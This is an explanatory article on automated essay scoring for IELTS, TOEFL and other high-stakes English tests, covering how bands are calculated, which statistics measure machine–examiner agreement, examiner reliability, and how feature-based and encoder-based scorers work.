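# Automated scoring of IELTS and other high-stakes English writing tests: reliability, fairness and feedback

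## How English writing tests are marked, and where machines do the marking

In automated essay scoring, a computer program gives an essay a score meant to match the one a trained examiner would give. It matters most in high-stakes tests, whose results decide something important for the candidate, such as a university place, a visa or registration as a nurse. The best-known high-stakes English tests are IELTS (the International English Language Testing System), TOEFL iBT, the Duolingo English Test, PTE Academic and the LANGUAGECERT exams. All of them ask candidates to write. IELTS employs people to mark its essays, while the other four use machines in official scoring. Many IELTS candidates still get their first "IELTS score" from a machine, because practice websites estimate the band an examiner would award.

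### The IELTS Writing test

The British Council, IDP IELTS and Cambridge University Press & Assessment jointly own IELTS. Its Writing component lasts 60 minutes and has two tasks. In Task 1, candidates taking the Academic version describe a chart, table or diagram, and those taking General Training write a letter. Task 2 is the same kind of task in both versions. According to IELTS Australia's *Calculate IELTS Writing band scores*, candidates have around 40 minutes to write a formal essay of at least 250 words responding to a point of view, argument or problem.

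Examiners judge each task on four criteria. The first criterion in Task 2 is task response, or how well the candidate develops an argument and supports it with evidence and examples. In Task 1 it is task achievement, which for Academic candidates depends heavily on identifying the chart's key features and giving an overview of them. The other three criteria apply to both tasks. IELTS defines coherence and cohesion as the clarity and organisation of the writing, including a logical order of ideas and suitable use of linking words and pronouns. Lexical resource is how varied and accurate the candidate's vocabulary is, and grammatical range and accuracy is how varied and accurate their grammar is.

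For each criterion, the examiner compares the writing with band descriptors, which describe typical performance at each level, and chooses a band from 0 to 9. The differences between neighbouring descriptors can be small. Before the IELTS partners revised the wording in May 2023, an essay at band 7 for task response had "a clear position", one at band 8 "a clear and well-developed position" and one at band 9 "a clear and fully developed position".

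Examiners found those upper distinctions hard to apply. *IELTS Writing Scales Review and Update*, published by the IELTS partners in 2023, summarises the research behind the revision, including a 2019 survey of 436 examiners, most of whom had taught English for more than a decade. Only 37% felt confident applying band 9 for task response and 44% felt confident applying band 8, compared with 64% to 84% for most of the other bands. For coherence and cohesion, 43% were confident at band 9 and 52% at band 8. Confidence was higher for vocabulary and grammar, though still lowest at the top. The partners then reworded the descriptors and tested them, first with 103 examiners marking 882 responses and later with 100 examiners who marked 1,000 responses under both the old and the new wording. Examiners in the first trial thought the new wording was an improvement. The survey measured confidence rather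 than accuracy, and it predates the current descriptors, but it is still a reason to be cautious about treating the examiner's score as a fixed standard, especially for the strongest essays.

### From criterion scores to a band

The score for each task is the average of its marks on the four criteria. Task 2 counts twice as much as Task 1, so the Writing score before rounding is (Task 1 + 2 × Task 2) ÷ 3. The result is then rounded to the nearest half band, as IDP IELTS explains.

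Take a candidate with these marks:

| Criterion | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task achievement / task response | 7 | 7 |
| Coherence and cohesion | 7 | 7 |
| Lexical resource | 6 | 8 |
| Grammatical range and accuracy | 7 | 7 |
| Average | 6.75 | 7.25 |

The weighted average is (6.75 + 14.5) ÷ 3, or 7.08, so the candidate receives a Writing band of 7.0. If the examiner had given one mark less on three of the four Task 2 criteria, the Task 2 average would have been 6.5, the weighted average 6.58, and the reported band 6.5.

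Each mark on a Task 2 criterion is therefore worth a sixth of a band, and each mark on a Task 1 criterion a twelfth. How many marks it takes to change the reported band depends on how close the average is to a rounding boundary. This candidate's average was some distance above the boundary. If a candidate's average is only just above it, losing one mark on one criterion lowers the reported band by half a band.

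Many practice tools score only a Task 2 essay, so they can at best estimate that essay's contribution to the Writing band. In the example above, a tool could correctly score Task 2 at 7.25, and the candidate would still not know whether the Writing band will be 7.0 or 7.5.

### Why half a band matters

Institutions use these scores to make decisions by setting a cut score, the lowest score they will accept. The overall IELTS band is the average of the Listening, Reading, Writing and Speaking bands, again rounded to a half or whole band. In the British Council's *How is IELTS assessed*, for example, section scores of 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 and 6.5 average 6.125 and give an overall 6.0. Strength in one skill can therefore make up for weakness in another in the overall band. Ofqual's *Notice of a Monetary Penalty in respect of Cambridge English* (2026), a decision by the regulator of qualifications in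 England, records that many of the organisations relying on IELTS also set minimum scores for the components.

In Britain in 2025, for example, the General Medical Council, which registers doctors, required 7.5 overall and at least 7.0 in every component. The Nursing and Midwifery Council required 7.0 overall and 7.0 in Listening, Reading and Speaking, but accepted 6.5 in Writing. A candidate with 8.0 in Listening, 8.0 in Reading, 7.5 in Speaking and 6.5 in Writing averages exactly 7.5. That candidate would meet the nursing requirement but fail the medical one, only because the Writing score is 0.5 too low, the smallest step on the scale.

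A candidate who misses a required score can take the test again. IELTS offers a One Skill Retake, which lets a candidate repeat one component without sitting the other three, but even this means more preparation and waiting. An error of half a band in a practice estimate therefore matters, because half a band, though small on a nine-point scale, can decide whether a candidate near a cut score is accepted or refused.

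### Who marks IELTS

Ofqual confirmed in June 2026 that trained human examiners mark both IELTS Writing and Speaking against defined criteria. According to IDP IELTS, two to four examiners contribute to each candidate's Writing result, and each must have a teaching qualification and extensive teaching experience.

A computer marks the Listening and Reading tests by comparing answers with a key written by human experts. Ofqual says the system uses no machine learning and does not adapt. A data fault in this system led Cambridge English to issue tens of thousands of incorrect results between 2023 and 2025. The system does not mark essays, so this was not a failure of automated essay scoring.

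Examiners mark IELTS essays, whether typed or handwritten. Taking a test on a computer is easily confused with having a computer mark it, and this confusion has probably become more common since IELTS (2026) announced that the paper-based test would end from the middle of that year. Where the change has come into force, candidates take IELTS on a computer, though in selected markets they can choose to write their Writing answers by hand. The skills assessed and the meaning of the results have not changed.

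So no machine awards an official IELTS Writing band. When a website gives an essay "band 7", it is predicting what examiners would do.

### TOEFL since January 2026

ETS, the American non-profit organisation behind TOEFL, introduced a new version of the test on 21 January 2026. The Writing section now takes 23 minutes and has twelve items. Ten are Build a Sentence questions, in which candidates put jumbled words into a grammatical order. The other two are continuous writing tasks. According to ETS's *Updated TOEFL iBT Test Overview*, candidates have seven minutes to write an email for a stated purpose and ten minutes to write a post of at least 100 words for an online class discussion. Both tasks are shorter than the IELTS Task 2 essay.

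ETS distinguishes two kinds of automatic marking in *TOEFL iBT Test*, its blueprint for the new version of the test. A program marks "Machine Scored" items by fixed rules, such as an exact match with the right answer. "AI Scored" items are open responses, which a program evaluates with language processing and machine learning. IELTS Listening and Reading would count as machine scored under these definitions. In TOEFL Writing, Build a Sentence is machine scored, at one point per question, while the email and the discussion post are AI scored, at up to five points each. Half of the section's twenty raw points therefore depend on how a program scores two short texts. ETS converts the total to a band from 1 to 6, in half steps. These bands are not equivalent to IELTS bands. A 5 on the new TOEFL scale corresponds to C1, the second-highest of the six levels in the Common European Framework of Reference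 for Languages.

It is harder to establish how much of the marking people still do, because ETS has described it in different ways. ETS's *Using AI for faster and better scoring* (2024), a leaflet about the earlier arrangement, says that both the AI and a human evaluate every response, and that a second human reviews it if they disagree. For the 2026 test, ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026) says that the AI engine scores Speaking and Writing responses, and that human ratings are used to train and oversee the engine. *2026 TOEFL iBT*, by Alayafı, Ertuğan and Demirdirek, reports that ETS representatives told staff from Sabancı University in Turkey, who attended an ETS event in November 2025, that not every response would necessarily receive human review. The paper also reports that ETS does not publish the proportion that does.

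The fullest official account is *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025), which ETS published three months before the change. It suggests that people do not score every response under the new system. The manual describes ETS evaluating the two writing tasks with its AI engines "as well as human scoring", which would also fit the old system, but it limits when people are involved. Human raters supply the score where the engine "lacks confidence or encounters difficulty", and certified raters regularly review a random sample of responses. Neither provision would make much sense if a person were already scoring everything.

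One passage in the manual does not fit this reading well. Manna and colleagues state, in describing how ETS manages its human raters, that more than one rater scores the responses from each test taker. Perhaps this refers only to the responses that go to people, or perhaps the engine counts as one of the raters; it is unclear from the manual which is meant. On balance, it seems that the engine now routinely scores TOEFL writing, and that people score the difficult cases and check a sample of the rest, in a proportion that ETS does not disclose.

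Under the 2024 arrangement, a human reader could catch any response that the engine scored wrongly. Now a human still reads responses that the engine has difficulty scoring, but if the engine confidently gives a response the wrong score, a human will see it only if it is in the sample.

### The Duolingo English Test and others

Duolingo relies on machines more openly. Its candidates briefly describe three photographs in writing, with a minute for each, then complete an eight-minute interactive task and a five-minute writing sample. They also summarise a conversation they have heard. The test's technical manual, *Duolingo English Test* (Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025), describes an automated system called the Duo Writing Scorer, which has separate models for the different kinds of task. Duolingo takes a weighted average of the grades to produce a Writing score between 10 and 160.

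Experienced English teachers also rate responses, but their ratings are used to train and evaluate the scoring models. In live testing, according to Duolingo, a program flags responses that are off-topic or gibberish, and proctors (the staff who supervise the test) review them. Neither account mentions human raters regularly helping to score ordinary responses.

Barkaoui and Woodworth, writing before the new TOEFL, used Duolingo and TOEFL as examples of opposite approaches. Duolingo used machine scores alone, while TOEFL combined them with human scores. That contrast is now much weaker. Pearson's PTE Academic has used automated scoring since its launch in 2009, and LANGUAGECERT also uses machines in its official scoring. IELTS is now the exception among the major tests in not using machines for official scoring.

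### Official scores, official practice and independent tools

The same technology can be used for official results and on free websites, but the risks are quite different. In official scoring, the machine's score goes straight to the university or the immigration authority, so an error can immediately harm people who may never learn of it. Outside control is also strongest over official scoring. Ofqual, for example, requires the awarding bodies it regulates to issue results that reflect what the candidate demonstrated, and it fined Cambridge English £875,000 for the Listening and Reading errors.

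The organisations that run or own the tests also offer official practice products. In one of these, IELTS Writing Assist, candidates complete a mock Writing test and, according to IELTS Australia's advertising, receive a personalised feedback report and a detailed action plan. Universities do not see the report, so an error in it cannot directly lose anyone a place. An error could still do harm, because candidates have good reason to trust an estimate from an owner of the test more than one from a stranger, and may book a test date or stop studying because of it. The official label does not show that an IELTS examiner has read the essay, and buyers would be wise to check who or what does the marking.

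Independent practice tools have no connection with the test owner, and the quality of their estimates depends on which essays and examiner scores their makers could obtain. PrepEx's *TOEFL 2026 Writing*, a preparation guide from one of these makers, describes its AI estimates as "practice feedback, not official results". That is accurate, but it gives candidates no idea of how far an estimate is likely to be from the real score. Practice tools also lack the check that every official test faces when candidates query their results. If a tool gives an essay 6.0 when the candidate's true Writing level is 7.0, the candidate will probably take a few more months of lessons and postpone the test, and the company may never find out about the error.

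## How agreement between machine and examiner is measured

Researchers measure how closely a program's scores match an examiner's by running the program on essays that examiners have already marked and comparing the two sets of scores. The comparison yields several statistics, and a provider can choose which to publish. The choice matters because a useless program can do well on some of these statistics.

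### A program that gives every essay 6.5

Suppose examiners give ten essays bands of 5, 5.5, 6, 6, 6.5, 6.5, 7, 7, 7.5 and 8.5, and a program gives all ten 6.5. The program agrees exactly with the examiners on two essays, is within half a band on six and is within one band on eight. Its provider could truthfully advertise that 80% of its scores are within one band of an examiner's, even though the program does not distinguish the best essay from the worst.

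In the formulas below, e is the examiner's band for an essay and m is the machine's. Over all n essays, e and m have averages E and M and standard deviations sₑ and sₘ, which measure how widely the bands spread around their average.

- Exact agreement = number of essays where m = e, divided by n
- Agreement within half a band = number of essays where |m − e| ≤ 0.5, divided by n
- Mean absolute error (MAE) = Σ|m − e| ÷ n
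- R² = 1 − Σ(m − e)² ÷ Σ(e − E)²
- Correlation (r) = Σ(m − M)(e − E) ÷ (n × sₘ × sₑ)
- Standardised mean difference = (M − E) ÷ sₑ

For the constant program, the distances between machine and examiner scores add up to 7.5 bands over ten essays, so the MAE is 0.75. R² is the share of the variation in examiner scores that the machine accounts for. The squared errors add up to 9.25, and the squared distances of the examiner scores from their average of 6.55 add up to 9.225. R² is therefore 1 − 9.25 ÷ 9.225, or −0.003, which is effectively zero. The correlation is undefined because the machine's scores never vary, so the formula would divide by zero. The standardised mean difference is −0.05, close to the ideal of zero, but this shows only that the program's average is close to the examiners' average.

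Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the most common statistic in research on essay scoring, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. To calculate it, researchers set up a grid with a row for each band the examiner could give and a column for each band the machine could give, and count the essays in each cell. They then work out how many essays each cell would contain if the two sets of scores were unrelated but each band came up as often as it really did. Each cell has a weight that grows with the square of the disagreement:

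QWK = 1 − Σ(weight × observed count) ÷ Σ(weight × chance count), where weight = (i − j)² ÷ (L − 1)²

Here i and j are the positions of the two scores on the scale, and L is the number of possible scores. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) uses this form for marks that rise in fixed steps, and the form works equally well for half bands. IELTS has 19 possible scores from 0 to 9, so band 6.5 is at position 14 and band 7 at position 15. Squaring makes a one-band disagreement count four times as much as a half-band disagreement, and a two-band disagreement sixteen times as much.

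The grid makes QWK look more mysterious than it is. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, showed that the top of the fraction is simply the sum of the squared errors, and that the grid is unnecessary. Their result can take this form:

QWK = 1 − (average squared error) ÷ (sₑ² + sₘ² + (M − E)²)

The denominator is the average squared error expected if the machine's scores were shuffled at random among the essays. Shuffling doesn't change the constant program's scores, so its average squared error and the denominator (0.9225 + 0 + 0.0025) are both 0.925, and QWK is zero.

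A well-known weakness of simple agreement is that an uneven distribution of scores can distort it. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021) points out that a system giving every essay the average or most common score can reach an accuracy of 60% or more while its kappa is 0. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) treats exact agreement as the less reliable measure because of this distortion.

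Real IELTS results are uneven in this way. Zou (2025) reports in *China ranks 35th among academic IELTS test takers in 2024-25* that nearly 60% of candidates from the Chinese mainland scored between 5.5 and 6.5 in the Academic test. A program that gave every candidate 6.0 would be within half a band for nearly 60% of them. These are overall bands, not Writing bands, but there is little reason to expect Writing to be very different. When most candidates sit in the middle of the scale, a scoring tool's rate of agreement within a band is informative only when compared with the rate a constant score would achieve on the same essays.

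### What the other statistics leave out

QWK and R² expose the constant program, but each statistic misses some kinds of error. Two more programs, marking the same ten essays, show this. The "strict" program always gives half a band less than the examiner. The "narrow" program stays close to the middle: 6, 6, 6, 6.5, 6.5, 6.5, 6.5, 7, 7 and 7.5.

| Statistic | Constant | Strict | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
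| Exact agreement | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Within half a band | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Within one band | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| MAE (bands) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| R² | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | none | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| QWK | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Standardised mean difference | −0.05 | −0.52 | 0.00 |

The strict program's scores correlate perfectly with the examiner's, although it never gives the right band. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it stays the same whether the machine is half a band or two bands too low throughout. For this reason, *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which brings together 65 studies of large language models, separates correlation from measures of agreement such as QWK. It uses QWK wherever a study reported it and a correlation only where it did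 not. Some authors also report the square of the correlation as "R²". For the strict program that would be 1.00 instead of 0.73, so readers need to know which formula was used.

The strict program may be the better of the two in practice, because adding half a band to every score would make it perfect. Adding the same amount to every score would not fix the narrow program, which gives the band 5 essay a 6 and the band 8.5 essay a 7.5. Yet the narrow program has a lower MAE and higher exact agreement. Its standardised mean difference is exactly zero because its overestimates of weak essays cancel out its underestimates of strong ones. MAE ignores the sign of each error and averages over all essays, so it does not show whether scores are too high or too low, or which essays are scored wrongly. A candidate who writes at band 8 therefore learns little from an MAE calculated mostly from band 6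 essays.

QWK is better than most of these statistics at exposing a useless program, but it is a poor basis for comparing programs tested on different essays. Suppose a program's average squared error is 0.25, a typical error of half a band, and its scores have the same average and spread as the examiner's. If the scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 1 band, QWK is 1 − 0.25 ÷ 2, or 0.88. If the essays come from a class of similar students, with a standard deviation of 0.5, QWK is 1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.5, or 0.50. The errors are the same size in both groups, but under the conventional labels that *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) adopts, agreement would be "almost perfect" in the first and "moderate" in the second.

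*Beyond Holistic Scores* lists this sensitivity to the distribution of scores among QWK's known limits. It also lists QWK's sensitivity to how the scale is defined and its fixed quadratic penalty, which may not match what a difference between bands means to a teacher. Vaughn and Justice mention the related objection that QWK treats all steps on the scale as equal, so a disagreement between bands 5 and 6 counts the same as one between bands 8 and 9, even if the gaps in ability differ. Albatarni and Elsayed, in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, found that QWK could be unstable or misleading depending on the number of essays, how unevenly the scores were distributed and the range of the scale.

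All this makes published values hard to compare. In the studies that Li and colleagues collected, QWK between large language models and human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Much of that range must reflect real differences between the models and how they were instructed, but some of it probably comes from differences between the sets of essays.

Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023), in *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores*, stress that a strong correlation between machine and examiner scores does not establish that both measure the same construct, in this case the ability to write in English. The two may give an essay the same score for different reasons. For instance, a program could rely on length and still agree with examiners as long as better writers also write more.

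### Examiners disagree too

Every formula so far treats the examiner's band as the right answer, but a second examiner might well have given a different one.

IELTS publishes a measure of how closely its examiners agree. It automatically re-marks a script when the candidate's Writing score differs markedly from their Listening and Reading scores. IELTS's *Test statistics* compares the original marks with these second marks and reports an inter-rater reliability of 0.92 for Writing in 2024–25, where 1 would be perfect consistency. The previous year's edition reported 0.95.

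Both figures are high, but they come only from scripts that looked out of line with the rest of the candidate's results, so neither is an estimate for ordinary scripts. It is hard to tell whether this selection raises or lowers the coefficient. Some of these scripts went for re-marking because the first examiner had made a mistake, which would lower it. They may also include an unusual number of very high and very low scores, which would raise it.

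*IELTS Writing Scales Review and Update* reports a trial of revised band descriptors in which at least six of the 103 examiners marked each script, allowing the researchers to estimate each examiner's severity. The share of examiners within 0.25 logits (the unit of the statistical model) of the median severity was 79% for Academic scripts and 71% for General Training scripts. Only three examiners were inconsistent enough to cause concern. These results are reassuring, but the researchers had left out any script on which earlier examiners differed by more than half a band, so the trial did not include the scripts most likely to divide examiners.

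Test makers often express reliability as a standard error of measurement, the typical distance between a reported score and the candidate's true level. IELTS gives the formula:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

ETS's *Reliability and Comparability of TOEFL iBT Scores* describes a candidate's true score as the average they would get over a great many equivalent tests if their English stayed the same. There is about a 68% chance that the true score lies within one standard error of the reported score, and about a 95% chance that it lies within two. For the pre-2026 TOEFL iBT Writing section, ETS reported a reliability of 0.80 and a standard error of 2.14 points on a scale from 0 to 30. The 95% range for a candidate who scored 24 would therefore be about 20 to 28.

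That reliability is much lower than the 0.92 for IELTS, but the two figures measure different things. The IELTS coefficient describes how closely two examiners agree on the same script, while the TOEFL coefficient reflects how consistently candidates performed across the two writing tasks, which depends partly on whether they happen to get topics that suit them. ETS argues that this method tends to give low values for a test with only two long tasks. To check the result, it also compared the Writing scores of about 20,000 people who took the test twice within 30 days in 2015 and 2016. The correlation was 0.81, almost the same as the original reliability estimate.

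IELTS publishes standard errors of 0.43 for Listening and 0.36 for Academic Reading, but none for Writing. We can estimate a rough range by assuming that Writing bands have a standard deviation of 1. With a reliability of 0.92, the standard error would be 0.28 of a band, and with the 0.80 that ETS found for TOEFL Writing, it would be 0.45. An error of 0.28 would make two pieces of writing a more precise measure than 40 Reading questions, which seems unlikely, so the true value is probably nearer to 0.45.

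IELTS uses the 0.92 figure to estimate the standard error of the overall band, which it puts at 0.17 for the Academic test, and describes the method as appropriately cautious. The method does not seem cautious for Writing, because agreement between examiners on one script leaves out the variation that a different topic or day would bring.

### The highest QWK a machine can reach

If examiner scores contain error, a machine that judged every essay perfectly would still disagree with them some of the time, and its QWK would be below 1. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, worked out how far below. The derivation rests on classical test theory, which treats any score as a true score plus an error:

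examiner's score = T + error

T is an essay's true score, the average it would get if a very large number of examiners marked it. Unlike the true level in the previous section, it describes a single essay rather than the candidate, who might write a better one next week. Uto assumes that examiners' errors average zero and that each examiner's errors are unrelated to the essay's true score and to other examiners' errors.

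Suppose the true scores of a set of essays have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 0.8, and each examiner's error has a variance of 0.2, so a typical error is about 0.45 of a band. Scores from one examiner then have a variance of 1.0. Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from true scores, so for one examiner it is 0.8. Averaging the scores of two examiners halves the error variance to 0.1, so the reliability of the average is 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or 0.89.

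Now let a perfect machine give each essay its true score, and compare the results with the average of the two examiners. The only thing the two sets of scores have in common is T, so their covariance (the extent to which they vary together) is the variance of T. Dividing that by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

r = var(T) ÷ (SD of T × SD of the average) = √(reliability of the average) = √0.89 = 0.94

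The last step turns the correlation into QWK. Rearranging the short formula for QWK given earlier produces

QWK = r × 2sₘsₑ ÷ (sₑ² + sₘ² + (M − E)²)

When the machine's scores have the same average and spread as the examiners', the fraction equals 1 and QWK equals r. The highest QWK a machine can reach in this example is therefore about 0.94. If only one examiner has marked each essay, as may well be true of the essays used to develop many practice tools, the same reasoning gives a maximum of √0.8, or about 0.89.

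Uto treats the last step as an approximation because real scores are rounded and limited to a fixed range. Uto tested it with simulated scores on a scale from 0 to 10. When examiner errors had a standard deviation of 2 points, a machine with access to every true score reached a QWK of 0.890, compared with a predicted 0.901. The QWK between two simulated examiners was only 0.683.

The gap between those last figures affects how to read developers' frequent claim that their system agrees with examiners better than examiners agree with each other. In the example above, two examiners would have a QWK of about 0.80 with each other. Uto also calculated that a machine whose errors are exactly as large as one examiner's would reach √(0.8 × 0.89), or 0.84, when compared with the average of two examiners. The machine appears better than the examiners when it is only as good as one of them, because it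 is compared with an average, which contains less error than a single score.

Uto then applied the method to two public collections of essays, ASAP, written by American school pupils, and ELLIPSE, written by learners of English. ELLIPSE is therefore closer to the tests discussed here, and its raters gave separate scores for six features, such as grammar and cohesion. The values below are averages over the eight ASAP tasks and the six ELLIPSE features.

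| QWK | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Two human raters with each other | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| A machine as accurate as one rater | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| A machine with no error | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| A standard fine-tuned model (BERT) | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| A stronger specialised system | 0.817 | 0.685 |

The results for the specialised systems come from other studies with slightly different set-ups, so they are not strictly comparable with the rest. They still suggest that machines have reached the accuracy of a single human rater on these collections but remain well short of what is possible. In *Beyond Score Prediction*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a large language model that reached 0.803 on ASAP, the best result among the methods of that kind they compared. That is almost exactly the level of one rater, though this comparison is also rough because Uto recalculated the human scores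 for some of the tasks.

The ELLIPSE column also shows that a QWK cannot be judged without knowing how reliable the human scores are. The QWK of 0.685 on ELLIPSE is lower than the 0.817 on ASAP, but the ELLIPSE raters agreed with each other so poorly that 0.685 is still well above the level of a single rater.

The weakest assumption is that examiners make their errors independently. If examiners share a tendency, such as being too generous to long essays, averaging two examiners' scores will not remove it. Uto acknowledges that the real ceiling would then be lower than the formula suggests. A machine trained on those scores can also learn the shared tendency, and it will then agree with the examiners more closely without being any more accurate. This would be especially serious if the tendency were a bias against certain groups of writers.

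### Allowing for examiner error

Another approach is to remove the examiners' error from the calculation. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) resembles R², but it compares the machine with the true score T:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared difference between m and T) ÷ var(T)

No one can observe T, but researchers can estimate both parts of the fraction if two people have marked at least some of the essays. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) sets out the method. The machine's average squared error against T is its average squared error against one examiner minus the variance of that examiner's error. Suppose that, in the example above, the machine's average squared error against one examiner is 0.4. R² is then 1 − 0.4 ÷ 1.0, or 0.60, which understates the machine's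 accuracy because half of the 0.4 is the examiner's own error. The machine's average squared error against T is therefore 0.2, and PRMSE is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75.

*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) describes proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) as a fairer measure of machine scoring than quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), and suggests comparing the machine's PRMSE with that of a second human rater. This requires double marking, which costs money, and a small company may not be able to arrange it.

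PRMSE can also lead to a very different conclusion from other statistics. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test item with a QWK of 0.86 and a standardised mean difference of 0.01, both normally good enough for official use, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. On the usual assumptions, a single set of scores could not produce all three figures. The calculations probably used different samples of responses, or scores on different scales. This is a good reason to check which essays each published statistic comes from.

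### From scoring error to wrong decisions

Candidates care less about these statistics than about whether they will get the band they need. Suppose a candidate's true level in Writing is 7.0 and the candidate needs 7.0, as doctors registering in Britain did in 2025. Suppose also that the machine's error follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the program rounds its estimate to the nearest half band. The candidate will be scored 6.5 or lower if the estimate before rounding is below 6.75, which happens when the error is below −0.25. The chance of an error that far below the average, half a standard deviation or more, is 31%.

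By the same calculation, a candidate whose true score is 6.5 has a 31% chance of wrongly receiving 7.0 or more. The table gives the chance of a wrong result for other sizes of error. Its MAE column converts each standard deviation to the more familiar statistic, which is about 0.8 times the standard deviation when errors are normally distributed.

| Standard deviation of error | MAE before rounding | Chance of a wrong result if truly 6.5 or 7.0 | Chance of a wrong result if truly 6.0 or 7.5 |
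|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 31% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 37% | 16% |

A mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.40 is small for a candidate far from the cut score, but for a candidate right beside it, almost one result in three is wrong. Halving the error would still leave about one in six wrong.

A test provider that checks only the total number of passes may not notice scoring errors. If the pass mark is 7.0, and 100 candidates are truly at 6.5 and another 100 at 7.0, a program whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 will pass about 69 of the stronger group and 31 of the weaker. The total of 100 passes is correct, but about 62 of the 200 candidates have the wrong result.

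If a program consistently scores low, candidates who deserve to pass are much more likely to fall short. If its scores are a quarter of a band too low on average, with the same standard deviation of 0.5, the chance that a candidate truly at 7.0 receives 6.5 or less rises from 31% to 50%. If they are half a band too low, it rises to 69%. The chance that a candidate truly at 6.5 receives 7.0 or higher falls to 16% in the first case and 7% in the second. Such a program would suit an institution that wants to avoid admitting weak writers, but it would be a bad guide for someone deciding whether to book a test.

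Even a perfectly accurate practice tool could not predict a candidate's result with certainty, because the official test has errors of its own. If the test's standard error is 0.28 of a band, the lower of the two estimates for IELTS Writing above, a candidate whose true level is 7.0 has a 19% chance of receiving 6.5 or less. With a standard error of 0.45, the chance is 29%. A candidate who needs 7.0 would be safer preparing until practice estimates are regularly at 7.5, provided that the tool is accurate at that level.

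## How a program turns an essay into a band score

The accuracy of a practice tool depends on what its program computes and on the scored essays its developers used. The oldest programs count features of an essay, such as errors and long words, and put the counts into a formula. Newer ones use neural networks, which developers either train to score essays or prompt with written instructions to do so. Many systems now mix these methods.

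An invented paragraph helps to show the differences. It comes from a Task 2 essay on whether university education should be free:

> Many people thinks that university education should be free. I disagree with this idea because governments have limited money. For example, in my country the goverment spends a lot on universities, but primary schools are still poor. If students pay a part of the cost, they will also study more seriously.

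The paragraph has 51 words and two clear errors, "thinks" and "goverment".

### Formulas built on measured features

The best-known program of this kind is e-rater, a scoring engine made by ETS. The features ETS lists for it cover vocabulary, organisation and development, idiomatic phrasing, style, and the proportion of errors in grammar, usage and mechanics. Engines of this type build each broad feature from narrower measurements. Chen, Zhang and Bejar (2017) call these microfeatures in *An Investigation of the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine’s Grammar, Usage, Mechanics*. In the sample paragraph, the mismatch between "people" and "thinks" would count as a grammar error.

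The program multiplies each feature x by a weight b and adds up the results:

m = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The weights come from essays that people have already scored. Regression finds the set of weights that makes the sum of squared errors, Σ(m − e)², as small as possible over those essays. Suppose it produced this formula, which is also invented:

band = 2.2 + 0.008 × words + 0.6 × average word length − 0.3 × errors per 100 words

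If the essay continues in the same style to 255 words, with an average of 4.88 letters per word and 3.92 errors per 100 words, the formula gives 2.2 + 2.04 + 2.93 − 1.18 = 5.99, which rounds to band 6.0.

A formula like this takes little computing power, and anyone can see how it reached the score. For example, errors lowered this candidate's score by 1.18 bands. But the formula doesn't represent meaning. If the candidate had written that primary schools are still "excellent" instead of "poor", the example would no longer support the claim that money is short. An examiner would probably mark the essay down for that, but the formula would score it about 0.01 of a band higher because "excellent" is a longer word.

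E-rater's features are much better than these three, but ETS's *How does the e-rater engine compare to human raters?* acknowledges that the engine cannot read and so cannot evaluate essays as people do. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite research which found that, compared with human raters, e-rater seemed more lenient on language errors, gave too much weight to organisation and development, and occasionally gave too little to content.

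### Encoders trained on scored essays

An encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, is a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers. Its makers first train it on a large amount of ordinary text by hiding some words and having it predict them from the words around them. To build an essay scorer, developers add a small scoring layer and continue the training on essays with known scores.

Qiu, Yan and Cai (2024), in *Large Language Models For Second Language English Writing Assessments*, did this with RoBERTa. The input was the question followed by the essay. The scoring layer computed a probability for each of the 19 possible bands from 0 to 9, and the most probable band was the output. Other developers use a regression layer, which works like the formula above but uses the network's own numbers instead of the measured features.

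The choice of layer affects what the program learns. If the correct band is 6.5, the usual training method for a 19-way choice penalises a confident 3.0 no more than a confident 6.0, because it ignores how far a wrong band is from the correct one. Regression penalises the squared distance, so the penalty for the 3.0 is 49 times as large.

An encoder can learn from examples that "people thinks" is wrong, without a programmer writing a rule for it. But the numbers it computes don't correspond to named features of the essay, so nobody can say how much the error lowered the score. Encoders of this generation usually process at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the end of a long essay may have no effect on its score.

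A more serious problem is that a trained encoder may work only on essays like those in its training set. Qiu and colleagues used two public collections of IELTS Task 2 essays, one from Kaggle and one from Hugging Face, both data-sharing websites. When they trained and tested RoBERTa on the same collection, its scores correlated with the human scores at about 0.73 for each collection. When they trained it on one collection and tested it on the other, the correlation fell to about 0.4.

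The errors were large too. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, and it is always at least as large as the MAE. The model trained on Kaggle had an RMSE of 1.74 bands on the Hugging Face essays, while giving every essay the average band would have produced an RMSE of about 1.2.

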